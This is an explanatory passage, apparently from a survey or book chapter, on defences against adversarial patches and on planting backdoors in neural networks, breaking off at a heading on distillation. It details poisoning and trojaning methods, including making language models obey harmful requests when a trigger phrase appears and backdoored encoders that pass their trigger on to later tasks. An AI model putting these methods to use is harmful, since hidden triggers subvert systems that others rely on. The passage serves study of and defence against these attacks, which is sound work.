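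The researchers ran this process in four versions, adding either one or three new patches per round and training on either the newest patches or all patches so far. They tested each detector with fresh patches made the same way, and used plain grey patches to control for occlusion.

Hardening barely affected average precision on clean images, which was 0.58 or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grey patches lowered the original detector's score to 0.52. In the version that used one new patch per round and no earlier ones, computed patches lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst.

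With three new patches per round, the detectors did better against patches like those they had just trained on. But they did worse against the previous round's patches than that round's detector had. Training on all earlier patches fixed this. Later detectors also did better than earlier ones on average, but newly computed patches still reduced their performance. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

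*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) argues that adversarial training is unrealistic because the defender must retrain the network whenever a new attack appears. In the turn-taking study, a single patch took about 3.5 hours to make on a high-end graphics card, so the 15 patches needed for five rounds of three would take over 50 hours. The defender must also train the detector five times. But the trained detector runs as fast as before, an advantage over defences that repaint or mask every image.

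Hardened detectors can also help attackers. Bayer and colleagues tested their patches on 21 ordinary detectors that had not been used in the process. Patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to these detectors when training included all earlier patches, though the trend was uneven. They tended to do less damage when training included only the newest patches. All 21 detectors were YOLO models trained on COCO, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to other designs.

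### How a defence can be proved safe

Chiang and colleagues responded to the failure of the early removal methods by developing the first certified defence against patches. For a given patch position, their method lets each pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the other pixels fixed. It then calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is under the patch and b is fixed at 0.5, its output must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no patch at that position can change the answer.

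The program has to repeat this for every position, and the ranges become too wide as they pass through a large network. The method was therefore practical only for small networks and small images. *PatchGuard++* (2021) lists five more certified defences that soon followed. Most compute each feature from only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. This also prevents the network from combining information across the image, and the best of them classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly.

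*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) can certify an ordinary classifier without changing its design. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions. The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, the patch is at most 32 pixels wide, and the defender wants six mask positions along each axis. The patch can start at any of 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 places along an axis. The distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

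s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33

m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis. The first covers pixels 0 to 63, so it contains every patch that starts between 0 and 32. A patch that starts at 33 falls under the second mask, and so on. The six positions per axis give 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

The defence runs as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
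2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every possible second mask to it. If all the answers with the second mask match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier labels the clean version correctly with each of the 36 masks alone and with every pair of different masks. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, so the check covers 666 masked images. If the classifier labels them all correctly, the defence will return the right answer whatever patch the attacker adds.

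The defence could return a wrong answer in the first round only if all 36 answers were wrong. But one mask covers the patch completely, so the result is the same as the clean image with that mask, which the classifier already got right in the check.

A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round either. One of the second masks covers the patch, and the classifier gives the right answer for the resulting image, which has two masks and no visible patch. This differs from the minority answer, so the defence rejects the minority answer.

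The last case is a wrong majority answer, which the defence would return only if no minority answer passed the second round. But the mask that covers the patch gives the right answer, which is in the minority. Adding any second mask produces one of the two-mask clean images from the check, all of which the model classifies correctly. The right answer therefore passes the second round, and the defence returns it instead of the majority answer.

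The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, because one mask hides the patch completely. It covers adaptive patches, transferred patches and a small sticky note with a misleading word.

### What the proof delivers

The next table gives results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image, about 32 by 32 pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass the check. ViT stands for vision transformer.

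| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT without a defence | 84.8% | – |
| ViT with PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResNet with PatchCleanser | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchGuard, the best earlier defence | 54.6% | 26.0% |

PatchCleanser lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its certified accuracy of 62.1% is higher than the clean accuracy of earlier certified defences. An image that fails the check may still be classified correctly under attack, so actual accuracy under attack may be higher than the certified figure. These figures date from 2022, and a classifier that is more accurate on masked images would raise them without any change to the proof.

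The guarantee applies to labelled test images, because the check requires the right answer. Results on these images can be used to estimate how often the defence will hold on similar ones, but they don't certify a new photograph.

The method is also slow. A clean image usually needs 36 runs of the classifier, and an attacked image can need about 36 × 36 in the worst case. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% because fewer masks must be larger. With two positions per axis, for example, each mask would have to be 128 pixels wide.

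The defender must also guess the largest patch that an attacker might use. If the guess is too small, the patch may be too big for any mask to cover, and the proof no longer applies. If it is too large, the masks hide more of the image than necessary. Certified accuracy is 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches covering a quarter of the image. The robot patches described earlier covered about 5% of the image and Dutta and Zhang's covered 14%, so the 2% setting would guarantee nothing against either. A physical patch also takes up more of the picture as it gets closer to the camera, which makes its size in pixels hard to predict.

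Relaxing the assumptions about shape and number lowers certified accuracy, and allowing more patches also requires more computation. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangle of up to that area. For one square patch covering 2% it was 63.2%, compared with 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. To certify an image against two patches, the defender must check combinations of up to four masks, and a set of 36 masks has 58,905 combinations of four different masks.

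It is easier to guarantee only that the system will raise an alarm when a patch would change its answer. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, offers this weaker guarantee and reached a certified rate of 74.3% with the same masks. But an attacker can force such a system to raise an alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

### Why detectors are harder to certify

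It is clear what it means for a classifier's answers on two masked images to agree. *AutoDetect* (2025) says detectors are harder to defend because their task is more complex. A mask can change a detector's list of boxes even without an attack. A 64-pixel mask may completely hide a distant pedestrian, so a missing box could mean that the mask covered the person or that a patch elsewhere suppressed the detection. In PatchCleanser's terms, the clean image fails the check because some masks hide an object the detector must report.

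Multiple patches are also a more serious problem in surveillance images, where several people may each wear one. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier masking defence, which removes patches without knowing their size, shape or location, works only when an image contains a single patch. They also describe a defence that raises an alarm when part of an image seems to contain an object that the detector has not reported. This can reveal a hiding attack but does not identify the missing object.

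### Is poor transfer a defence?

Keeping a network's weights secret can help protect it against patches, but only if the attacker can't test them on the network itself. He must then rely on transfer from a surrogate, and patches often fail on networks unlike the surrogate. In the road tests with commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations succeeded, although the cars' memory of signs probably contributed to the failures.

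An attacker who can query the victim model may not need transfer. Dutta and Zhang estimated gradients from the answers to 12,000 queries and caused untargeted errors in 89% to 97% of images on five classifiers. Their patches stay fairly close to the original pixels, so occlusion can explain little of the errors. For object detectors, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's confidence scores. It starts with a small patch, tries promising positions and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases, with a median patch area of 8.3%. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a system best when its operator also limits queries and hides the scores.

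An operator can also run several different models and take a majority vote. Suppose an attacker has the weights of one of three models and makes a patch that fools it 90% of the time. If the patch fools each of the others 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, it wins the vote with probability

0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.17

If the patch fools each of the other models 60% of the time, it fools the vote about 79% of the time. Voting helps a great deal when the patch transfers poorly, but the benefit becomes small as transfer improves. Real models also tend to fail on the same images, which would reduce the benefit further.

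Fernandez and colleagues tested this kind of defence by combining the predictions of their three driving models. This lowered the attack success rate by 8.3 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but between 58% and 64% of attacks still succeeded. They attribute most of each model's vulnerability to its image encoder, the part that is similar in all three.

They also computed one patch on all three models together. At the pedestrian crossing, it succeeded 64.3% of the time on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. The patch computed on LeapVAD alone did better on all three, by about 1 to 8 points, though most of these differences could be due to chance. The models apparently had enough weaknesses in common that the attacker gained nothing from optimising on all of them.

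Combining models that do different jobs may help more. Sharma and colleagues note that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors. An attacker who knows that a system uses both can optimise a patch against both, but would then have to find a pattern that satisfies two quite different objectives.

How much ensemble training weakens a diverse system depends on which models the attacker can obtain. The adversarial clothes beat nine defences after optimisation on several defended detectors, but all nine protected the same underlying detector. Schaeffer and colleagues' images, computed on eight models at once, transferred only to models nearly identical to ones in that set. An operator who combines public models, or lightly fine-tuned versions of them, should therefore expect much less protection than one whose models don't closely resemble any that an attacker can download.

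## How a backdoor is planted in a network

Anyone who builds a system from downloaded models has to trust the people who trained them, because any of those people may have planted a backdoor with a trigger as ordinary as a yellow sticky note.

### Two kinds of training example

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked out the standard method for an attacker who trains networks for other people. The customer specifies the architecture, keeps back some test images and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on them. To plant a backdoor that passes this check, the trainer does the following:

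1. Copy some randomly chosen training images and paste the trigger k onto the copies.
2. Label the copies with the target class t.
3. Add the copies to the original images and train the network on both.

Pasting works as it does for a patch, with the trigger k in place of the patch and a mask m of the same kind. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger pasted on, training minimises the error on both kinds of image:

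minimise over θ: Σ L(x, y; θ) + Σ L(T(x), t; θ)

The first sum covers the original images x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the poisoned copies. Unlike in a patch attack, the pattern stays fixed and the weights θ change.

Clean accuracy hardly changes because the network can easily tell apart the images in the two sums. Suppose the trigger is one white pixel in a corner that is black in every ordinary image. A single unit in the network could compute a = max(0, c − 0.5), where c is the brightness of that pixel, and add 20a to the target's score. On a clean image, c and a are both 0, so the scores do not change. On a triggered image, c is 1, so the target's score rises by 10, which multiplies its odds against any other class by about 22,000.

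Gu and colleagues describe the ideal backdoor as three networks in one. The first gives the normal answer, the second gives the attacker's answer, and the third checks for the trigger and selects which answer to output. The customer would notice the extra networks, so the researchers tested whether an ordinary architecture can learn all three jobs.

### The digit and street-sign experiments

The first test used a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner was always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered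 digits.

They also trained a network to add one to any digit with a trigger, so that a 3 became a 4. This is harder, because the network still has to recognise the digit before it can add one. The network gave the intended wrong answer for more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the ordinary network.

The attack worked even when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training images. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but increased the error on clean digits. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, later trained 225 digit networks with a backdoor that turned zeros into nines, and 225 without one. The backdoored networks averaged 98.85% accuracy on clean digits, compared with 99.02% for the others, and the backdoor worked 99.92% of the time.

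For street signs, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American roads and a Faster R-CNN detector, which had to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
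|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is true for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb. The bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean speed limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. Most of this drop does not show in the average, but a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed it. The paper does not report what share of the sign images was poisoned.

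Another version of the attack made the detector give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. The experiment also tested the square on an ordinary detector, a control for occlusion that many patch studies lack. The square lowered the ordinary detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of the detector with the backdoor fell to 1.3%, so the planted behaviour explains nearly all of the damage.

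In a street test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Like the test with the banana and the printed toaster patch, this test covered only one scene, so it doesn't give a success rate.

In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer learned to detect the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as usual. This is close to the ideal design of a separate trigger detector, but it arose through training.

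### A backdoor without the training data

Many developers publish a network's weights but not its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can download such a network, add a backdoor and republish it. The paper's main example was VGG-Face, a 38-layer face-recognition network.

The attacker first picks the trigger's shape, such as a small Apple logo, and its position, but leaves its colours open. He then looks in one of the middle layers for a neuron that he can easily control. He chooses the neuron n with the largest sum of absolute weights from the layer before it, Σⱼ |W(j, n)|, where W(j, n) is the weight from neuron j to neuron n.

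Next he computes the colours k inside the mask m that bring the neuron's activation aₙ as close as possible to a high value v:

minimise over k: (v − aₙ(m ⊙ k))²

In one case, this raised the activation of the chosen neuron from 0 to 107. The same procedure had no effect on a neuron picked at random, and the backdoor made with that neuron worked on only 47.4% of the images, compared with 91.6% for the chosen neuron.

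The attacker still needs training images, so that the network still recognises the people it was trained on after the backdoor is added. For each person, he starts with an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network recognises it as that person with high confidence. These substitute images usually look nothing like the person, but they work for training. He then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, using each substitute image twice, once with its own label and once with the trigger added and the target's label.

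With an Apple logo as the trigger, the altered network recognised 75.4% of clean faces, 2.6 points fewer than the original. It labelled photographs carrying the trigger as the target 95.5% of the time for people it was trained to recognise and 100% of the time for strangers. Strangers are probably easier to misidentify because the network has no strong competing answer for them.

Making the substitute images for VGG-Face took Liu and colleagues 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. This contradicts their claim that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex network. They used a laptop, though, and the attack is still far less work than training such a network from scratch.

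Another attack used a billboard as the trigger for a backdoor in a network that steers a car in a simulator. The network had learned to turn slightly right whenever the billboard was in view, and the car eventually left the road.

### Why this trigger has to be computed

A BadNets trigger can be any sticker, but Liu and colleagues had little success with arbitrary logos. A logo tends to affect many neurons slightly but none strongly. For the logo to determine the output, the attacker would have to amplify many weights, which also changes the output for clean images. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem because they could train on the original data, so the network learned to detect the trigger itself. The computed trigger therefore compensates for not having the original data, and not every backdoor needs one.

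The method of Liu and colleagues lies somewhere between a patch and an ordinary trigger. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as finding a natural trojan in the network and strengthening it by retraining. Both steps matter. When Liu and colleagues computed the trigger to raise the target's own output, much as a patch attacker would, no later layers were left to retrain. That trigger worked on only 18.7% of known people and 39.7% of strangers, compared with 100% for both when they used an inner neuron.

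The trigger's colours depend on the weights leading to one neuron, so the trigger is tailored to one network. The neuron in the same position in another network may respond to something quite different. An attacker who wants the same sticker to work on several networks would do better to choose any design and poison each network's training data.

### Poisoning by an outsider

In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker runs the whole training process, and in Liu and colleagues' attack, he has the finished weights. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the network or the rest of its training data and can only add a few labelled images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might.

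The attack was tested on DeepID, a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker chooses the person he wants the network to mistake him for and labels all the added images with that person's name. The table shows how few images he needed.

| What the attacker adds | Images added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One face with slight random noise | 5 | 100% |
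| Various faces with purple sunglasses | 57 | About 90% |
| Various faces with a faint cartoon | 115 | 83.0% |
| Various faces with a faint random pattern | 115 | 97.4% |

The five noisy copies create a backdoor that only that one face can trigger, while the sunglasses work for anyone who wears them. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% with the first two attacks, about the same as the 97.83% of an unpoisoned network.

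Training used the same number of images of every person in each round, and the average person had about 470. For a target with that many images, the 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of everything the network saw under that name. The attack is therefore less surprising than the poisoned images' share of the whole dataset, about 0.01%, suggests.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. Digitally edited images were not enough to train this backdoor, so they added real photographs of the four people not being tested. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images in all, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, it failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned images the attack succeeded from at least one of the five angles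 for each person.

Unlike the computed spectacle frames of Sharif and colleagues, which had to be made for a particular wearer, these trigger glasses are sold in shops, and several people can share them. However, the attacker has to get access to the training data first.

### When the trigger has to be hidden

Whether a trigger can be conspicuous depends on who sees it and when. If the attacker trains the network, the customer never sees the poisoned images, so a bright yellow square in them raises no suspicion. If an outsider supplies the poisoned images, someone checking the data may see them. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, there may be nobody watching.

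Chen and colleagues exploited this difference by blending the trigger into the image at two strengths:

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

A random pattern is hard to see in a face at a strength of α = 0.2. The attacker can train the network with this faint version and use a stronger one later. With 115 poisoned training images, the attack succeeded 1.8% of the time when the attacker used the pattern at a strength of 0.1, 53.7% at 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.5.

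A trigger that must also be faint in use is a much greater handicap. Liu and colleagues varied the transparency of theirs:

| Transparency | Success on known people | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

But a faint trigger doesn't hide a wrong label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 using the BadNets method. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole training set by how poorly each label fitted its image. A person who inspected the 300 worst would have found about 20 of the poisoned images, with labels such as "bird" on pictures that were clearly not birds.

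### Poisoning with correct labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides poisoning attacks into dirty-label attacks, which use wrong labels, and clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct. Turner and colleagues found that the obvious clean-label attack, which puts the trigger only on real pictures of the target class, barely works. Even when they put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with "bird".

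Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image x to increase the error of a separate network with weights θ′:

maximise over x′: L(x′, y; θ′), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 300

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 255, so a change of this size moves each value by about 5 if it is spread evenly. People can still see the bird, but the change makes it hard for the network to recognise during training, so the network relies on the trigger instead.

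This is an unusual use of transfer because the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate to confuse the victim during training, not afterwards. A surrogate with a different architecture, trained on a different dataset, also worked, though less well.

The attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes with only 75 altered images, or 1.5% of the target class. Turner and colleagues then checked whether the network relied on the trigger. During training, its error on the poisoned images was low, but its error on the same images without the trigger stayed high. When they poisoned every image of the target class, the trained network could not recognise that class without the trigger.

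Making images hard to classify is not enough. Turner and colleagues also used an image generator to blend each image towards another class, which worked less well than adversarial changes. A little random noise helped the attack, but a lot harmed it. They suggest that blurred or noisy images contain too little evidence for any class, so the network learns to use the trigger when other evidence is missing. The attacker, however, needs the trigger to override a clear picture of a dog. Adversarial changes add evidence for a wrong class, so the network learns to let the trigger override such evidence.

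These tests used a visible trigger and no data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. Augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but one copied into all four corners worked even better than before. Turner and colleagues then made the trigger faint, changing pixel values by only 16 steps. The attack now needed about 300 images, 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version almost always succeeded.

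*Checkerboard* (2026) computes its trigger from a fixed formula, so the attacker can design it without training data or a trained surrogate network. Earlier clean-label attacks that didn't train a surrogate were much less effective with few poisoned images. *Checkerboard* reports better results than previous clean-label attacks with norm-bounded triggers, which suggests that carefully inspecting labels will stop even fewer attackers than Turner and colleagues' results implied.

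### Changing the weights or the architecture

An attacker who delivers a finished network can also set some of its weights by hand. Gu and colleagues include this in their description of the attacker, but they planted their own backdoors with poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues tried editing weights directly, by looking for neurons that responded to an arbitrary logo and strengthening their connections to the output. The resulting network classified only 65% of clean faces correctly and responded to the logo 64% of the time. No small group of neurons responded to the logo much more than the rest, so there was no good place to edit.

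An attacker who also controls the architecture can build the trigger detector as a separate part. In Gu and colleagues' three-network design, the network that handles clean images is unchanged, so clean accuracy suffers only if the detector mistakes a clean image for one with a trigger. A customer who specified the architecture would notice the addition, but someone who downloads a complete model might never compare it with a published design. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposes an attack that requires no retraining on poisoned data, so a defender who checks only the training data would not find it.

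### Phrases as triggers

In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or a phrase. Liu and colleagues had already tried this on a small network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. A five-word sequence in a 64-word input made the network classify it as positive in 90.8% of cases, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by 3.5 points.

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

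Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and trained more models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models.

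The planted behaviour was harmless. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P per token, where P is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 200 means the text is as unpredictable as random choices among 200 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

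The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, a share more than 20 times as large. As with the white pixel in the corner, part of the explanation may be that ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little directly to make the model unlearn the response. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

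The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. In one test, researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to obey harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Phrases similar to the trigger did not activate the backdoor. They got comparable results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

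The main experiment tests the "near-constant" claim only roughly. It used just three document counts, which place each model's threshold somewhere between 100 and 250. The largest model could therefore need up to two and a half times as many documents as the smallest, and the experiment would not have detected it. That difference would still be small compared with the twentyfold increase in data, but the results do not justify assuming that 250 documents would be enough for models many times larger than 13 billion weights.

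The figure also does not apply to every behaviour. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and for researchers to measure, but a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a specific harmful action in a specific situation may need many more examples. The attacker must also get the documents past any filters the developer uses. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant.

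## How a backdoor passes from one model to another

An arbitrary trigger has no special effect on a network that never learned to respond to it. The yellow square that triggered the street-sign backdoor lowered an ordinary detector's accuracy by only 8 points. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) pasted a white square into pictures from ten equally common classes. A clean classifier assigned 10.38% of the pictures to the attacker's class, close to the 10% expected without the square.

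An attacker who wants one trigger to work on several models cannot rely on the trigger pattern alone. Each model has to acquire the backdoor from poisoned training data, copied weights or another model's outputs.

### Shared training data

A poisoned dataset can plant the same trigger in every network that trains on it. The attacker needs no surrogate model, because each network learns the trigger from the data. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to backdoor language models of four sizes, and later work tested models from different developers.

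In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor on small models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. The trigger was a rare string of characters, meant to make the model give a fixed refusal. When the string came at the end of the instruction, 150 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor in the Llama and Gemma models. A Qwen model with half a billion weights learned it only with help from a larger model that already had the backdoor. The same poisoned data can therefore work on quite different models, but not on all of them.

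### Retraining for a new task

Many developers adapt a downloaded network instead of training their own. They usually keep the early layers, which detect general shapes, and retrain the last few on their own images. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this retraining. They took a detector trained on American road signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

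| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the ordinary backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5 points. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 25%, but that figure fits only the network strengthened 20 times, whose accuracy on triggered signs is 25.1 points below the honest network's. That network is also 4.4 points less accurate on clean signs, which a careful user might notice.

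The backdoor is in the last convolutional layer, which contains the three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20 or 100.

The retrained network makes more mistakes, but the attacker does not control which ones. This is probably because clean Swedish signs hardly activate the trigger neurons. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds it, so the new weights leading from these neurons stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons send a strong but essentially random signal to the output.

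### Triggers tied to a representation

To choose the wrong answer in a task that does not exist yet, the attacker has to tie the trigger to something that will survive retraining. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, tie it to the representation of the target class in an inner layer, and call the result a latent backdoor. Suppose the attacker publishes a network that recognises celebrities and expects a company to adapt it to recognise its employees. He collects photographs of one employee and proceeds as follows:

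1. Retrain the network with the employee as an additional class.
2. Compute a trigger that makes other people's photographs look like the employee's in the chosen inner layer.
3. Adjust the weights to make this match closer.
4. Put back the original last layer, which has no label for the employee.

The third step uses the objective

minimise over θ: E[L(x, y; θ) + λ‖F(T(x)) − φ‖²]

Here L is the usual error on clean images, T(x) is image x with the trigger added, F is the representation in the chosen layer and φ is the typical representation of the employee. The company completes the backdoor when it trains a new last layer on the employee's photographs. This layer learns to assign the employee's name to representations near φ, including those produced by images with the trigger.

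Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a square trigger covering 4% of the image. The attacker had either one image of the target or between 3 and 50.

| Later task | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success, several images | Attack success, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.0% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| Road signs | 84.7% | 85.6% | 100% | 70.1% |
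| Faces | 97.4% | 91.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Irises | 90.4% | 90.8% | 100% | 78.6% |

The paper describes clean accuracy as comparable, although it fell by 5.6 points for faces. The attack also worked when the attacker's photographs came from a different source than the victim's. It succeeded every time with stop signs photographed on a phone. It succeeded 99.8% of the time for a politician whose pictures came from a web search, but only 60% of the time when the network carried backdoors for nine politicians at once.

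The backdoor depends on every layer up to the one that holds the match. Yao and colleagues placed the match in the 14th of the face network's 16 layers, and the attack's success rate fell to zero when the user retrained any earlier layer.

In the road-sign task, the attacker had to compute these triggers, much as he would compute a patch, because random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time. A trigger computed this way might also have some effect on a network without the backdoor. The comparison with such networks covers only accuracy on clean inputs, so it does not show how much of the attack's success came from the altered weights.

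### One encoder, many tasks

Jia and colleagues do report that control. They attack image encoders, such as CLIP's, which developers use as the basis for many different classifiers. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled images and at least one reference image r of the target class, such as a picture of a truck from the web. He starts with a clean encoder f and produces an altered one, f′:

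minimise over f′: −E[s(f′(T(x)), f′(r))] − λ₁·s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂·E[s(f′(x), f(x))]

Here s is cosine similarity. The first term makes the representation of any image with the trigger similar to the truck's. The second keeps the truck's representation unchanged, so that a later classifier will still recognise it. The third does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

The trigger was a plain white square in the bottom right corner. Each developer left the encoder unchanged and built a classifier on top of it. The table shows how often the classifier output the target class.

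| Encoder | Later task | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | German road signs | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | German road signs | 5.37% | 99.33% |
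| CLIP, with class names only | German road signs | 1.96% | 99.82% |

The clean rate for house numbers is high because the target, the digit one, is the most common class in that dataset. In most cases the later classifier's clean accuracy changed by less than one point. The attack on CLIP used pictures from CIFAR-10, so the attacker did not need CLIP's own training data.

The later classifier gave triggered images whatever label it gave the reference image, so the attack's success depended on the choice of reference. With three different pictures of trucks, the attack succeeded 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% of the time. The classifier recognised only the first as a truck. When all three pictures were used together, the attack succeeded 99.24% of the time.

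Every classifier built on a backdoored encoder contains the altered weights, so this attack, unlike a patch, does not depend on features that two networks share. A vision-language model built on such an encoder would receive the same altered representation, but its projector and language model might respond to it differently. Jia and colleagues tested only classifiers.

### Why a plain trigger drops out in distillation

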